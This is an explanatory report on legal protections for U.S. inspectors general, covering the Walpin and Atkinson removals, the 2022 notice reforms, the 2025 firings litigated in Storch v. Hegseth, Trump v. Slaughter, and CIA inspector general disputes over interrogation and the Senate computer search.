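Walpin had been investigating Kevin Johnson, a former basketball player and self-described friend of Obama who had since become mayor of Sacramento. Johnson's charter school had allegedly misused AmeriCorps grants, for example by having members wash his car. At a board meeting on 20 May, Walpin criticised the agency's leaders and the settlement they had reached in the case. The board's chairman, who had raised money for Obama's campaign, went to the White House that afternoon to complain about Walpin.

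After members of both parties objected to Obama's letter, the White House gave fuller explanations. It first pointed to a federal prosecutor's complaint about Walpin's conduct. On 16 June, Eisen wrote to three senators that Walpin had been "confused, disoriented" at the May meeting and that the agency's bipartisan board had unanimously asked for a review.

Republican staff working for Grassley and Representative Darrell Issa challenged that account in *The Firing of the Inspector General* (2009), a Senate Finance Committee and House Oversight Committee report. They found that Eisen had apparently relied on the chairman and on two agency officials whom Walpin had criticised, and that nobody at the White House had asked Walpin for his side. Walpin's deputy told them that Walpin had merely lost his place in his notes. The staff belonged to the opposition party and did not get all the White House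 documents, so their findings are not conclusive. They do show that much was in dispute, and the President's letter had mentioned none of it.

Walpin sued to get his job back and lost. In January 2011, Judge Henderson (2011), in *Walpin v. Corporation for National and Community Services*, gave the appeals court's two answers:

1. **Leave is not removal.** Walpin had stayed on the payroll until 18 July, more than 30 days after the letter. The law delayed his removal but gave him no right to keep working in the meantime.
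2. **Lost confidence is a reason.** The law told the President to give "reasons" without requiring any particular detail, so one sentence met its "minimal statutory mandate".

The court also observed that Congress had wanted the 30 days for discussion with the President, and that a discussion had taken place. But Walpin was shut out of his office at the time.

The decision was narrow. Walpin had asked for mandamus, an order that makes an official carry out a duty, and courts grant it only where the duty is clear. Henderson found no clear duty to explain the removal further or to leave Walpin at work. The court did not consider whether it could instead declare the removal unlawful, because his lawyers had not raised that argument in time. The ruling also concerned the general statute for IGs, not the IC IG's own clause, although the wording of the two was much the same.

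Still, by April 2020 the White House had a model for a removal letter in Obama's letter about Walpin, which had survived in court. Obama's and Trump's removals followed the same procedure, but the stakes were different. Walpin had investigated an ally of the President, while Atkinson had reported the existence of a complaint about the President's own conduct. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Obama administration eventually gave senators more information about why it removed Walpin. It reports no similar explanation to senators from Trump about Atkinson.

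### What Congress changed in December 2022

Congress responded with the Securing Inspector General Independence Act of 2022, part of Public Law 117-263. The act fixed the two weaknesses that the Walpin ruling exposed and added rules on who may take over. The changes to removal notices apply to the IC IG, the CIA's IG and the IGs under the general statute.

| Subject | IC IG's statute before | IC IG's statute after |
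|---|---|---|
| Explanation to the intelligence committees, 30 days ahead | "the reasons for the removal" | "the substantive rationale, including detailed and case-specific reasons, for the removal" |
| Inquiries into the IG | No disclosure rule | The President names whoever is investigating, or has investigated, the IG on a related matter, and includes any completed findings |
| Leave in the 30 days before removal | No specific limit | Allowed only if the President determines that the IG's presence poses a listed threat |
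| Leave at other times | No specific limit | Only the President can impose it, usually with 15 days' written notice and detailed reasons |
| Acting successor | The President could choose an official from elsewhere in the intelligence agencies | The IG's deputy by default, or someone from an IG's office after 30 days' notice |

Congress kept the 30-day period but replaced the single word "reasons" with wording that includes "case-specific", according to the U.S. Code's amendment notes. Earlier removal letters could have applied to any IG with only the name changed. The new wording appears to rule that out by requiring the President to write something about the particular inspector.

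A President who relies on an allegation of misconduct must also disclose any related inquiry into the IG. If the inquiry is complete, the letter must include its findings, so the President cannot cite an accusation and omit that investigators rejected it. If the inquiry is unfinished, the President need only identify who is conducting it. The White House could therefore still remove an IG based on an untested accusation.

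**Nonduty status** is the statute's name for leave that keeps an official in the post on paper but out of the office. Congress had previously allowed any personnel action "otherwise authorized by law" except transfer or removal, which included paid leave. The IC IG now normally stays at work throughout the final 30 days. The DNI can no longer impose leave at all, which matters if the DNI is under investigation.

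The exception for threats is broad. The IC IG's statute takes its list of grounds from Title 5 of the U.S. Code. The list covers danger to people, destruction of evidence and damage to government property, but it ends with anything that would "otherwise jeopardize legitimate Government interests". The President must specify which ground applies, explain why in detail and disclose any inquiry behind the decision. But the President alone decides whether the exception applies, and the committees may not receive the explanation until the day the leave begins.

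A President may also be able to get around the rule by starting the leave before giving notice of removal. The law forbids the President to "place" an IG on leave during the last 30 days, but read literally, it allows leave that has already begun to continue. A President could give 15 days' notice of leave, wait for it to start, and then send the 30-day notice of removal, so that the IG would be absent for the whole final month. Congress would still receive detailed reasons for the leave while the IG was at work, which is more than it received in 2020.

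**Successors.** When the IG dies, resigns or is "otherwise unable to perform" the job, the deputy takes over. The President can choose someone else, but only a sufficiently senior person from an IG's office who has relevant skills. Unless already an IG, that person must have worked in such an office for at least 90 of the previous 365 days, not counting time as an acting IG. The President must also tell the intelligence committees 30 days in advance why the person already doing the job should not continue.

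The rule is stricter while an IG is on leave. The deputy serves as acting IG, and if the deputy cannot, the President may choose only from that IG's staff. No one may serve as acting IG in more than one post at a time.

This removes one of the main incentives to dismiss an inspector, the chance to install a friendlier one immediately. But the clause does not mention dismissal, so it helps only if an IG whom the President has dismissed counts as "otherwise unable to perform". Lawyers have long argued about the same phrase in the general law on vacancies, and Congress could have settled the question here by adding the word "removed".

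### The 2020 removal under the new rules

Under the 2022 rules, the one sentence about lost confidence in Trump's letter of 3 April 2020 would not have been enough. If Trump had sent a letter that met those rules, Atkinson would have kept working until 3 May unless Trump had identified a listed threat. Atkinson could have finished reports, briefed the committees and answered the President's criticisms while he still had access to his files.

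His deputy would then have taken over, assuming the successor rules apply to a dismissal. Monheim's job as an agency's general counsel would not have allowed Trump to choose him, because the job was not in an IG's office.

The removal itself would still have gone ahead, because Congress now requires the President to explain a removal but does not require the reasons to be sound. At the briefing on 4 April, Trump said that Atkinson had passed on a report Trump considered fake, had not examined the call record and was politically hostile. Those reasons were detailed and specific to Atkinson, so they would probably have satisfied the new wording if Trump had put them in the letter.

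### Why Congress stopped at notice

In October 2007 the House passed a bill that would have given IGs seven-year terms and let the President remove them only on one of nine grounds, including malfeasance and gross mismanagement. The Project On Government Oversight's *Lessons Learned from Obama's Removal of CNCS Inspector General* traces the for-cause provision to Representative Jim Cooper and lists "permanent incapacity" as the first ground. Walpin's one confused appearance at a board meeting would hardly have met that test, so the White House would have needed a better case for removing him. The bill would also have made it harder to remove an IG who was merely poor at the job.

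The final law, the Inspector General Reform Act of 2008, required only notice. This weakens the eight senators' argument in 2020 that Congress had meant IGs to be removed only for wrongdoing or failure to perform their duties. A Senate committee stated a similar intention in its report, but Congress did not write it into the statute.

The 2022 reform again left out a for-cause rule. It also gave neither Congress nor its committees the power to block a removal, however unconvincing they find the reasons. Nor did it add a remedy to the IC IG's statute for cases where a President ignores the notice requirement, so the statute does not void such a removal or direct a court to reinstate the IG. The committees can hold hearings, and senators can refuse to confirm a replacement, but a President who is content with an acting IG may not mind the delay.

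One reason for caution is that the Constitution gives executive power to the President, and the Supreme Court has often treated dismissing executive officials as part of that power. In *Myers v. United States* (1926), it struck down a requirement that the Senate consent to the removal of certain postmasters, which makes a congressional veto over an IG's dismissal very hard to defend. In *Seila Law v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (June 2020), it ruled that Congress could not shield the bureau's single director from dismissal without cause.

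The argument for protecting an IG from removal is stronger than for protecting the head of a regulator, because an IG makes no rules for the public and cannot order an agency to do anything. But an IC IG sees the country's most closely guarded secrets, and a President might reasonably object to being unable to remove someone untrustworthy. The Congressional Research Service warned in January 2023 that further limits on removal could raise separation-of-powers concerns and end up in court. A notice requirement is easier to defend because it leaves the decision with the President.

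Congress has given IGs stronger protection where someone other than the President can remove them. At agencies run by a board or commission that appoints its own IG, two-thirds of the members must agree in writing to a removal. The Postal Service's IG has the strongest protection, because removal requires cause and the agreement of seven of the nine governors.

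## Did the notice requirement hold when it was tested in 2025?

The notice requirement did not hold. On 24 January 2025, four days after returning to office, President Trump dismissed about 17 IGs with immediate effect, without giving Congress notice or reasons. A federal judge later called the breach of the law "obvious" but refused to reinstate the IGs who had sued.

### The dismissals of 24 January 2025

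The eight dismissed IGs who later sued had all received much the same two-sentence email from the White House personnel office. The *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (Storch, Missal, Grimm and colleagues, 2025) reproduces one, which told the IG that "due to changing priorities" her position was "terminated, effective immediately", and thanked her for her service. Most accounts give the number of dismissals as 17, though the Partnership for Public Service's *statement on one-year anniversary of mass firings of inspectors general* (2026) counts 16.

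Phyllis Fong, the Agriculture Department's IG since December 2002, believed the email had no legal effect and went to work on Monday. She held several meetings before staff cut off her computer access, took her phone and deactivated her badge. The other agencies also shut their IGs out of buildings, email and files.

The 2022 rules required Trump to give Congress detailed reasons specific to each IG 30 days before removing them, and the IGs should normally have stayed at work during that time. "Changing priorities" would not have met this requirement even in a letter to Congress, because the same phrase was used for the IGs at both the Agriculture Department and the Defense Department.

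The rule is not hard to follow. In March 2024 President Biden told Congress that he was removing the IG of the Railroad Retirement Board, gave reasons specific to the case, and waited the required 30 days. The IGs' council had investigated that IG and found misconduct.

Trump told reporters the day after the dismissals that they were "a very standard thing to do". He said he did not know the IGs, but that some people thought some of them were unfair or not doing their job. He did not say which IGs. On 28 January Chuck Grassley and Richard Durbin, the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked him for the notice and reasons that the law required. He had not publicly answered by the time the IGs sued two weeks later.

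### Which intelligence posts were affected

The most important loss for intelligence oversight was Robert Storch, the Defense Department's IG. His office had about 1,865 civilian employees, and its remit included the NSA and the department's other intelligence agencies. Trump had previously nominated Storch to be the NSA's IG, a post he held from 2018 to 2022. Trump also dismissed Cardell Richardson, the State Department's IG, whose remit included that department's intelligence work. Richardson had previously been IG of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency.

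Neither the IC IG nor the CIA's IG was among those dismissed, because both posts had fallen vacant some weeks earlier. The dismissals therefore tested the general statute that covers most federal IGs. No court has yet had to apply the separate notice clauses for the IC IG and the CIA's IG.

The IC IG's notice clause offers little more protection than the general statute's. Both use the same key words, "detailed and case-specific reasons", and the IC IG's clause adds no penalty or remedy. A President willing to ignore one would have no obvious legal reason to follow the other.

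The two vacancies also let Trump choose new intelligence IGs without having to remove the old ones and explain why. The Senate had confirmed Peter Thomson as the CIA's IG by September 2025, according to Government Executive's *Fired watchdogs can’t be reinstated despite Trump’s ‘obvious’ law breaking, court decides* (2025). Christopher Fox became IC IG that October, after an acting IG had handled the complaint against Gabbard. A notice requirement protects an IG who wants to stay, but it doesn't apply when one chooses to leave, whatever the reason.

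### Storch v. Hegseth

Storch, Richardson, Fong and five other IGs sued on 12 February 2025. They asked the court to declare that the emails had no legal effect, to order the agencies to let them work, and to award back pay. They accepted that a President may remove an IG without a cause such as misconduct, but argued that he has to follow the procedure first and that they still held their posts until he did.

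The government made two main arguments. Law360's *STORCH et al v. HEGSETH et al* (2025) summarises the first as a claim that the statute's text does not require the President to wait 30 days after notifying Congress before dismissing an inspector general. This is hard to reconcile with the statute, which requires him to send his reasons "not later than 30 days before the removal". It also would not have helped the government much, because Trump had not notified Congress at all. The second argument was that Congress cannot limit the President's power to remove these officials.

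Judge Ana Reyes ruled on 24 September. "President Trump violated the IGA. That much is obvious," she wrote of the Inspector General Act, in words quoted by The Washington Times (2025). But the IGs wanted an injunction, a court order that would have put them back to work. A court normally grants one only to prevent irreparable harm, meaning harm that money cannot make good later. Reyes held that they had not shown any, for two connected reasons reported in Law&Crime's *Federal judge says it's 'obvious' Trump broke the law*:

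- The IGs had lost the chance to work for 30 days, and that "is not irreparable harm".
- If she reinstated them, Trump could send Congress the proper notice and lawfully remove them 30 days later.

She called the missing notice "a statutory violation, not a structural breach". She praised each of the eight by name and wrote that they "deserved better from their government".

The judge found that Trump had not complied with the statute, but she did not decide whether the statute is constitutional or whether the IGs were owed back pay. She paused the case because the Supreme Court was about to hear a dispute over the President's power to dismiss a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and its decision might settle both questions.

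### Why the rule has no effective remedy

Gerald Walpin's claim failed partly because the duty to give "reasons" was vague. Congress replaced it with a clear duty in 2022. Trump plainly breached that duty in 2025, but the IGs he fired did not get their jobs back.

The statute gives an IG little protection because a President can remove one for any reason he is willing to put in writing. An unlawful dismissal therefore deprives the IG of about a month in the job, rather than the years that might be lost if the law allowed removal only for misconduct. A court that measures the harm this way will see little reason to step in.

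When a President skips the notice, the committees lose their chance to object in time, and the public may lose whatever the IG would have finished or reported in the last month. They lose the most from a missing notice, but they were not parties to the case, so Reyes had to ask what the eight plaintiffs had lost. Twenty-nine Senate Democrats filed a brief supporting the IGs, but this did not make them parties.

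To protect the 30-day notice period, a court would have to act within days of the dismissal. If Trump had sent proper notice on 24 January, the removals could have taken effect on 23 February. The IGs sued with 11 days of that period left, and Judge Reyes denied their request for emergency relief two days later. She held the main hearing on 27 March and ruled eight months after the dismissals.

According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*, Reyes worried at the March hearing that Trump might immediately put reinstated IGs on leave and then remove them. The 2022 rules restrict such leave, though with a broad exception. She also said she was uncomfortable letting him break the law without consequence. So far the violation has had no consequence, though back pay remains possible.

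A President who wants an IG gone therefore has less to lose by ignoring the rule than by obeying it. Obeying it gives the IG a month to finish reports, brief the committees and rebut the specific claims in the President's letter. Ignoring it leads to bad publicity, a lawsuit and perhaps a bill for wages, which the Treasury would pay.

Congress could write into the statute that a dismissal without notice is void, and that the IG keeps the post, pay and access to files until a proper notice period has ended. The plaintiffs say the law already means this. An explicit clause would at least force a judge to rule on whether the IG still held office, although the government would then argue that the clause is unconstitutional.

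### What Trump v. Slaughter decided

Reyes's pause ended on 29 June 2026, when the Supreme Court decided the FTC case six to three. Trump had fired Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic commissioner, in March 2025 because her service was "inconsistent with" his administration's priorities. The law allowed him to remove her only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and he had not accused her of any of these.

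In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court held that this protection from dismissal violates the separation of powers. The Constitution gives the executive power to one President. The argument is that officials who use that power act on his behalf, so he must be able to remove them at will, or voters could not hold him responsible for what they do. The Court overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had let Congress protect FTC commissioners from dismissal.

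The Supreme Court's FTC decision did not strike down any part of the IG statutes, because they do not require a President to have cause to remove an IG. But it makes such a requirement much less likely. The House's 2007 plan to let Presidents remove IGs only on nine listed grounds would now come before a Court that has just rejected a similar list for the FTC.

An IG could still argue that the job differs from an FTC commissioner's. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) quotes the Court's view that an agency uses executive power when it "executes" a mandate from Congress "against private parties". The FTC issues binding rules for companies, decides cases against them and sues them. An IG does none of this, although the power to subpoena a private company comes closer to acting against private parties. The Court declined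 to define the outer limits of executive power, so the argument has some room. But an IG works inside an executive agency, under its head, and so probably has at least some executive power.

The Court did not rule on notice requirements, which were not at issue. Three parts of the decision and its aftermath bear on them:

- **The rejection of "certain processes".** Slaughter's lawyers had argued that Congress may reasonably let the President remove some officials only "for certain causes and through certain processes". The Court refused to adopt reasonableness as the test. A lawyer for the government could cite this against a notice rule, but the Court was mainly worried that the test would let Congress put whole departments beyond the President's control.
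- **Lower-ranking officers.** The decision does not explicitly address "inferior officers", who work under someone who reports to the President. The Congressional Research Service thinks it puts in doubt whether Congress can impose any removal procedures for those whom a department head or a court appoints. Some intelligence IGs have been appointed by their own agencies, as Richardson was at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. The question is less direct for the IC IG, whom the President appoints.
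- **The breadth of the language.** Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that some of the majority's language was "exceptionally broad" and could give Trump direct control over virtually all federal employees.

A notice rule requires the President to explain a removal and to delay it, and the delay now looks more vulnerable than the explanation. Writing a letter leaves him free to remove whomever he likes, but waiting 30 days means keeping an official he no longer trusts. The official summary of the *Slaughter* decision objects to laws that "saddle him with those with whom he cannot work". In 2022 Congress made the delay more useful by keeping the IG at work throughout, but this also gave the government a stronger constitutional objection. If a court struck down the waiting period and kept the duty to explain, Congress would hear the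 reasons only after the IG had left.

### The Federal Reserve exception

On the same day, the Court ruled against Trump in *Trump v. Cook*, a case about his attempt to dismiss a governor of the Federal Reserve, the central bank, for cause. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, describes the ruling as a narrow one, based on the administration's failure to let her argue her case. The governor kept her job because the administration had skipped a procedure, but the IGs had lost theirs even though it had skipped one in their case too.

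| Case | Official | What the law required before removal | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Storch v. Hegseth* | Eight IGs | 30 days' notice to Congress with specific reasons | Trump broke the law, but the judge refused reinstatement |
| *Trump v. Slaughter* | FTC commissioner | Inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance | The Court struck down the requirement |
| *Trump v. Cook* | Federal Reserve governor | Cause | The Court upheld the requirement and faulted Trump for not hearing her side |

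The difference probably comes from the purpose of each procedure. When a President needs cause to dismiss an official, a hearing can change the result because the official may show that the accusation is false. A President doesn't need cause to remove an IG, so an IG who refuted every sentence of the President's letter could still lose the job. The letter also goes to Congress, not to a judge.

The governor's protection is unlikely to extend to IGs. The Court relied on the Federal Reserve's "distinct historical tradition", which goes back to the early national banks, and the law firm Paul, Weiss attributes the result to the Federal Reserve's unique role in setting monetary policy. By contrast, Congress created most IG posts in 1978 or later, inside departments that the President runs.

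### Back to Judge Reyes

The IGs' case resumed after *Slaughter*. In July 2026, Reyes set out the next steps towards summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, including a conference in the week of 24 August. As of 22 July, almost 18 months after the emails, the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse listed no relief for the IGs.

The remaining claim may matter beyond the money, because Reyes would probably have to decide whether the notice requirement is constitutional before she could award back pay. She avoided that question in 2025. *Myers v. United States*, the Supreme Court's most important early decision on dismissals, also began with a claim for back pay, brought by a postmaster. He lost, and the government has cited the decision since then.

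### The argument over presidential control

The administration's best argument is that the President should be able to replace IGs because voters can only blame him if one does the job badly. Nobody elects IGs, yet each has a large staff, can demand documents and can damage a department with a report. Eric Soskin, a former IG of the Transportation Department, supported the government in court. In *Brief of Amicus Curiae Hon. Eric J. Soskin* (2025), he treats removal at will as the Constitution's overwhelming default and argues that its narrow exceptions do not cover IGs. *Slaughter* has since strengthened his position.

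The administration's case against these particular IGs is much weaker. The White House called them "rogue, partisan bureaucrats who have weaponized the justice system", but IGs cannot prosecute anyone. Trump had nominated Storch as IG of the NSA and Hannibal Ware as IG of the Small Business Administration. Fong had been the Agriculture Department's IG under four earlier administrations, two from each party, including Trump's first. If the administration had evidence that any of them had acted in a partisan way, it should have presented it in a letter to Congress.

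Critics believe that Trump wanted less scrutiny. *Undoing Accountability* (2026), by the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, says that several removals came soon after critical reports or after an IG passed complaints to Congress. It also questions whether most of the replacements are independent. One example is Cheryl Mason, the new IG at the Department of Veterans Affairs, whom Democrats criticised because she had been a senior adviser to the department's secretary.

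The January emails are weak evidence of retaliation for particular reports. Trump had been back in office for only four days, and he fired about 17 IGs at very different agencies at once. That looks more like a new administration removing officials it had inherited, or whose successors it wanted to choose. The firings can still weaken oversight, because every remaining IG learned how quickly the President could dismiss them and how few consequences he would face.

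The two sides disagree less about the law than their rhetoric suggests. Reyes described the President's authority to remove IGs as "undisputed", and the plaintiffs were asking only for a month's notice and a reason. The administration needs a strong version of its constitutional argument to show that even this is too much, because a President who must explain a dismissal still has complete control over who stays.

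### Pressure that needs no dismissal

A President can also weaken IGs without dismissing any of them, and the notice requirement does not apply to most of the methods.

Piper's *Weakening the watchdogs*, an analysis for the Partnership for Public Service, found that more than 70% of Senate-confirmed inspector general (IG) posts were vacant, up from 32% when Trump took office. *By leaving over 55% of presidentially appointed IG posts vacant*, from the ethics group CREW, gives a lower figure, perhaps because CREW counted at a different time. By either count, most of the offices had no confirmed head. The Senate had filled the Defense Department vacancy by confirming Trump's nominee.

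An acting IG is easier to replace than a confirmed one. By September 2025 Trump had replaced the acting heads of three IG offices. One was René Rocque at the Education Department, who had told Congress that department officials were stonewalling an inquiry into staff cuts. According to Government Executive, the law allowed this as long as each replacement came from an IG's office. That requirement keeps out complete outsiders but does not protect an acting IG who reports obstruction.

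The White House budget office decided that the Council of the Inspectors General on Integrity and Efficiency would receive no funding for fiscal year 2026, although the council had money in its account. CREW calls this unlawful and says it left the council unable to operate. The council trains IG staff, runs the website that publishes IG reports, and is one of the bodies from which the IC IG may borrow an independent lawyer.

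For the 2027 fiscal year, Trump asked Congress to give the IGs of Cabinet departments 12% less on average than in 2024. The proposed cut was 28% at the Justice Department, whose IG oversees the FBI, but 6% at Defense and 4% at State. The Transportation Department's IG office used its right to object publicly, warning that a 13% cut would "substantially inhibit" its work. The IC IG has a similar right to comment to Congress, which may be more useful than the notice requirement because Congress controls the funding and can act on those comments. Piper notes that Congress had not let IG funding fall on average since 2024, despite repeated requests for cuts.

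Congress has less control over staff numbers, because an administration can leave jobs unfilled or pay people to resign even if the budget stays the same. By 31 May 2026 the average Cabinet department's IG office had 19% fewer staff than in December 2024, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *Oversight diminished* (2026). The administration had not expected to reach that level until the end of the 2027 fiscal year. Public Citizen found a fall of about 12% across all federal IG offices, as Government Executive (2026) reported in April.

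The same analysis by the Partnership for Public Service compares the number of reports from the offices between October 2025 and March 2026 with the average for 2020 to 2024. Its figures for staff cuts cover a different period, from December 2024 to the end of May 2026.

| Measure at Cabinet departments' IG offices | Change |
|---|---|
| Audit reports | 15% fewer on average |
| Investigative reports | 25% fewer on average |
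| Treasury: staff and investigative reports | 31% fewer staff, 55% fewer reports |
| Education: staff and investigative reports | 28% fewer staff, 54% fewer reports |
| Housing and Urban Development: staff and investigative reports | 25% fewer staff, 59% fewer reports |

These figures do not measure the quality of reports, so a trivial audit counts as much as one that exposes a major fraud. The period also included a 43-day government shutdown, which would have reduced output under any President. But the three offices with the deepest staff cuts also had the steepest falls in investigative reports, so lost staff probably explain much of the decline. Investigations are easy to drop because an IG can usually choose whether to open one.

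Half-yearly reports also reached the public more slowly. Those for April to September 2025 took 106 days on average, twice as long as usual, and the Homeland Security IG's took nine months. The shutdown caused part of the delay, and most offices had returned to their usual timing by the next round. Even so, an agency head can delay bad news by holding a finished report for a while, without altering it.

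These staffing and output figures exclude the IC IG and the CIA's IG, because neither belongs to a Cabinet department. The averages include departments that do intelligence work, such as the Treasury, but do not separate that work from the rest. The Treasury's IG lost almost a third of its staff, but outsiders cannot tell whether the people who left had clearances for its intelligence programmes.

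Pressure on the IC IG could also come from inside the office, where an adviser to the DNI was reportedly placed. If the report is correct, the risk would depend more on whom the adviser answers to than on the adviser's title. The statute gives the IG the final say over hiring, so an adviser whom the IG chose and supervised might do no harm. An adviser who still answered to the DNI could tell the DNI which inquiries were under way and who had complained, and the President would not have to notify Congress.

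## Do the findings change conduct, and are the people who report protected?

Findings by intelligence IGs usually lead to a written record, a referral to prosecutors or a new rule. They rarely cause a programme to end or a senior official to lose their job. Employees who say an agency punished them for reporting wrongdoing have seldom won their cases.

### What followed the 2004 interrogation report

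In May 2004 John Helgerson, the CIA's inspector general, reported that interrogators had used unauthorised methods and gone far beyond the Justice Department's advice on waterboarding. His office told the department in a letter on 2 July that the review was meant to document and assess what the CIA had done and to develop recommendations (CIA Office of Inspector General, 2004). Any further action was up to the CIA, prosecutors and Congress.

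The quickest result came in late May 2004, when George Tenet, the CIA director, suspended the harsh techniques until he had new legal advice. According to the Senate intelligence committee's 2014 study, a Justice Department lawyer had noticed that the waterboarding Helgerson described did not match what the department had approved. The CIA resumed the techniques that summer, and the programme formally ended only in January 2009, under President Obama.

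The CIA gave the full report to the Justice Department and both intelligence committees in 2004. By August 2009 the department had convicted one person over the treatment of prisoners, a CIA contractor who reportedly beat a man to death, according to FindLaw. Leon Panetta, then the CIA director, defended this record in a letter to staff that National Review published, writing that the agency had referred allegations of abuse for possible prosecution and that career prosecutors had examined the report.

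Eric Holder, the new Attorney General, took a different view after reading the report. On 24 August 2009, the day the government released a redacted version, he opened a preliminary investigation into whether interrogators had broken the law. KPBS (2009) reported that the administration also announced a new interrogation team, with members from the FBI and other agencies and overseen by the White House, which reduced the CIA's authority over interrogations.

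Holder promised not to prosecute anyone who had acted in good faith and within the department's earlier legal advice. Human Rights Watch (2009) wanted the investigation to include the senior officials who had authorised the methods. It argued that junior staff who went beyond the letter of those authorisations might still have relied on their spirit.

John Durham, the prosecutor Holder chose, was already investigating the CIA's destruction of its interrogation tapes. In November 2010 he decided not to bring charges over the tapes, the Los Angeles Times reported in *U.S. won’t charge CIA officers in destruction of tapes* (2010). The Justice Department closed the rest of his inquiry in 2012, also without charges.

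Helgerson's report could show that interrogators had gone beyond what a legal opinion allowed. But the opinion protected those who had stayed within it, and Holder's investigation did not target the officials who had requested or written the opinion.

### The CIA director investigates the inspector

In 2007 the CIA's director, Michael Hayden, who had run the NSA during Stellar Wind, ordered an inquiry into Helgerson's office. Senior operations officers had complained to Hayden that Helgerson criticised them unfairly, according to the Los Angeles Times (2007). Hayden chose Robert Deitz, his former general counsel at the NSA, to lead the inquiry.

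Officials need some way to complain about a careless or biased investigator, but Hayden was a poor choice of judge because Helgerson's office was reviewing some of the CIA's most sensitive programmes, including interrogation. Members of Congress and former CIA officials called the inquiry an attack on the IG's independence. Talking Points Memo's *CIA Wraps Up Probe of Its Own Inspector-General* quotes the agency's spokesman calling it "a straightforward management review".

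The inquiry ended in February 2008 with two new posts. A quality control officer would monitor how the IG's staff handled evidence and testimony, and an ombudsman would hear complaints about unfair treatment. The Los Angeles Times' *CIA places controls on its inspector general* presented these as limits on the office. The Project On Government Oversight later gave a milder account, in which Helgerson had rejected at least two of the review team's proposals, chosen both officers himself and had them report to him.

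By that account, the new posts did little harm and may have made the office fairer. The inquiry could still have made Helgerson's staff more cautious, because it showed them that senior officers who disliked a report could get the director to investigate its authors.

### The search of the Senate's computers

In 2009 the Senate intelligence committee began studying the CIA's interrogation programme. The agency would not send millions of secret documents to the Senate, so it built a computer network at one of its own sites, where the committee's staff could read them. The staff also had drives on the network for their own work.

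By January 2014, CIA lawyers suspected that the committee's staff had obtained the agency's internal summaries of the documents, which the agency considered privileged. Two lawyers had three IT employees look through the drive used by the committee's majority staff. John Brennan, the CIA's director, ordered a halt on 14 January, but the Office of Security still ran a keyword search of the staff's emails on the network and read some of them. On 7 February, the CIA's acting general counsel reported the Senate staff to the Justice Department for a possible crime.

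The IG, David Buckley, opened an investigation after Dianne Feinstein, the committee's chairman, complained to Brennan. He referred the CIA employees' conduct to the Justice Department, which declined to open a criminal investigation of either side. An anonymous Senate aide told PBS that this was partly because the computers belonged to a CIA network that the agency was entitled to monitor.

Buckley finished his report in July 2014. Brennan drafted a letter to Feinstein conceding that the report supported her concern about improper access, but he never sent it. VICE News later obtained the draft. In August 2014 Brennan appointed a board to consider discipline for the five employees Buckley had named. Evan Bayh, a former senator who had served on the intelligence committee, chaired the board. The other members were Bob Bauer, a former White House counsel, and three senior CIA officers.

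The CIA Office of Inspector General's *Report of Investigation Agency Access to the SSCI Shared Drive on RDINet* (2014) and the CIA's *Final Report of the Rendition, Detention, and Interrogation Network Agency Accountability Board* (2015) disagree on almost every point.

| Question | Buckley, July 2014 | The board, December 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Had the CIA agreed to stay out? | Yes. Letters from 2009 created a "common understanding" that only IT administrators could enter, and only to run the network | There was no signed agreement, and no understanding about what to do after a suspected security breach |
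| Did the five act improperly? | Yes | No. They acted reasonably in investigating a possible breach |
| What about the emails? | The Office of Security searched all of them and read some after Brennan's order to stop | Staff read five emails of no substance. This was clearly inappropriate, but it was a mistake and none of the five had made it |
| Was the report of a crime justified? | No. It had no factual basis and relied on inaccurate information from the two lawyers | There was too little evidence that any of the five had supplied inaccurate information |
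| Were the IT staff candid with the IG? | No | There was too little evidence to say they were not |

The board had some good arguments. CIA staff had searched the Senate's side of the network before, sometimes because Senate staff asked them to find a document. One of the lawyers had told colleagues to keep the new search narrow and not turn it into a "fishing expedition". The board also found weaknesses in Buckley's work. Attendance records suggested that someone he said was at the first search was on leave that day. The board recommended that the IG's office keep complete records of its interviews, so that others could judge whether a witness had been candid.

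The board's argument about access is less convincing. In 2010 the CIA had removed 926 documents from the Senate's side without asking, and the board concluded that the committee therefore knew the CIA did not regard those drives as off limits. But a committee staffer had objected in an email that the CIA should not enter the drives on its own, and the White House had agreed that the CIA should not remove documents again without notice. The episode at least made the CIA aware that the committee disagreed.

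The board could consider only the five people Buckley had named, who did not include the security staff who read the emails. Neither inquiry found Brennan at fault, although one lawyer said Brennan had repeatedly told him to find out whether Senate staff had opened or printed the summaries. Buckley found no evidence that Brennan had ordered the lawyers' request to the agency's computer monitoring team. The board attributed the conflict to a misunderstanding about how much intrusion his questions would require.

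The CIA accepted the board's recommendation that nobody be disciplined. It also accepted several changes in procedure (CIA, 2015). It would put any future agreement on a shared network in writing, review such networks every quarter, and try not to make one officer responsible for both running a programme and overseeing its legality.

A critique in Just Security described the case as part of a longer pattern in which the IG documents misconduct and CIA management then excuses it. Some disagreement between an investigator and a disciplinary panel is healthy, because an accused employee should get a second hearing. But here the director chose the panel, three of its five members worked for him, and his own instructions were part of the dispute.

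### The review of 190 reprisal complaints

An intelligence employee who reports wrongdoing risks losing a promotion, a security clearance or a job. The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 covers federal employees in unclassified work, but Congress excluded intelligence employees from it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protections* (2019). In October 2012 President Obama issued Presidential Policy Directive 19, which forbids reprisals against intelligence employees who report through approved channels.

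Under the directive, an employee who suffers a reprisal complains first to the agency's own IG. If that IG finds no reprisal, the employee can appeal to the IC IG, who may convene a panel of three IGs to review the decision.

In October 2016 the IC IG's office assigned six inspectors to examine how six agencies were handling these cases. The office stopped the inspection in April 2017, when the report was nearly finished, and never released it. The Daily Beast obtained internal memos and in February 2018 published the figures, which cover allegations that the agencies' IGs received from 2010 to 2016.

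| Agency | Allegations received | Investigated |
|---|---|---|
| CIA | 62 | 13 |
| NSA | 56 | 12 |
| Defense Intelligence Agency | 50 | 19 |
| The other three together | 22 | 17 |
| Total | 190 | 61 |

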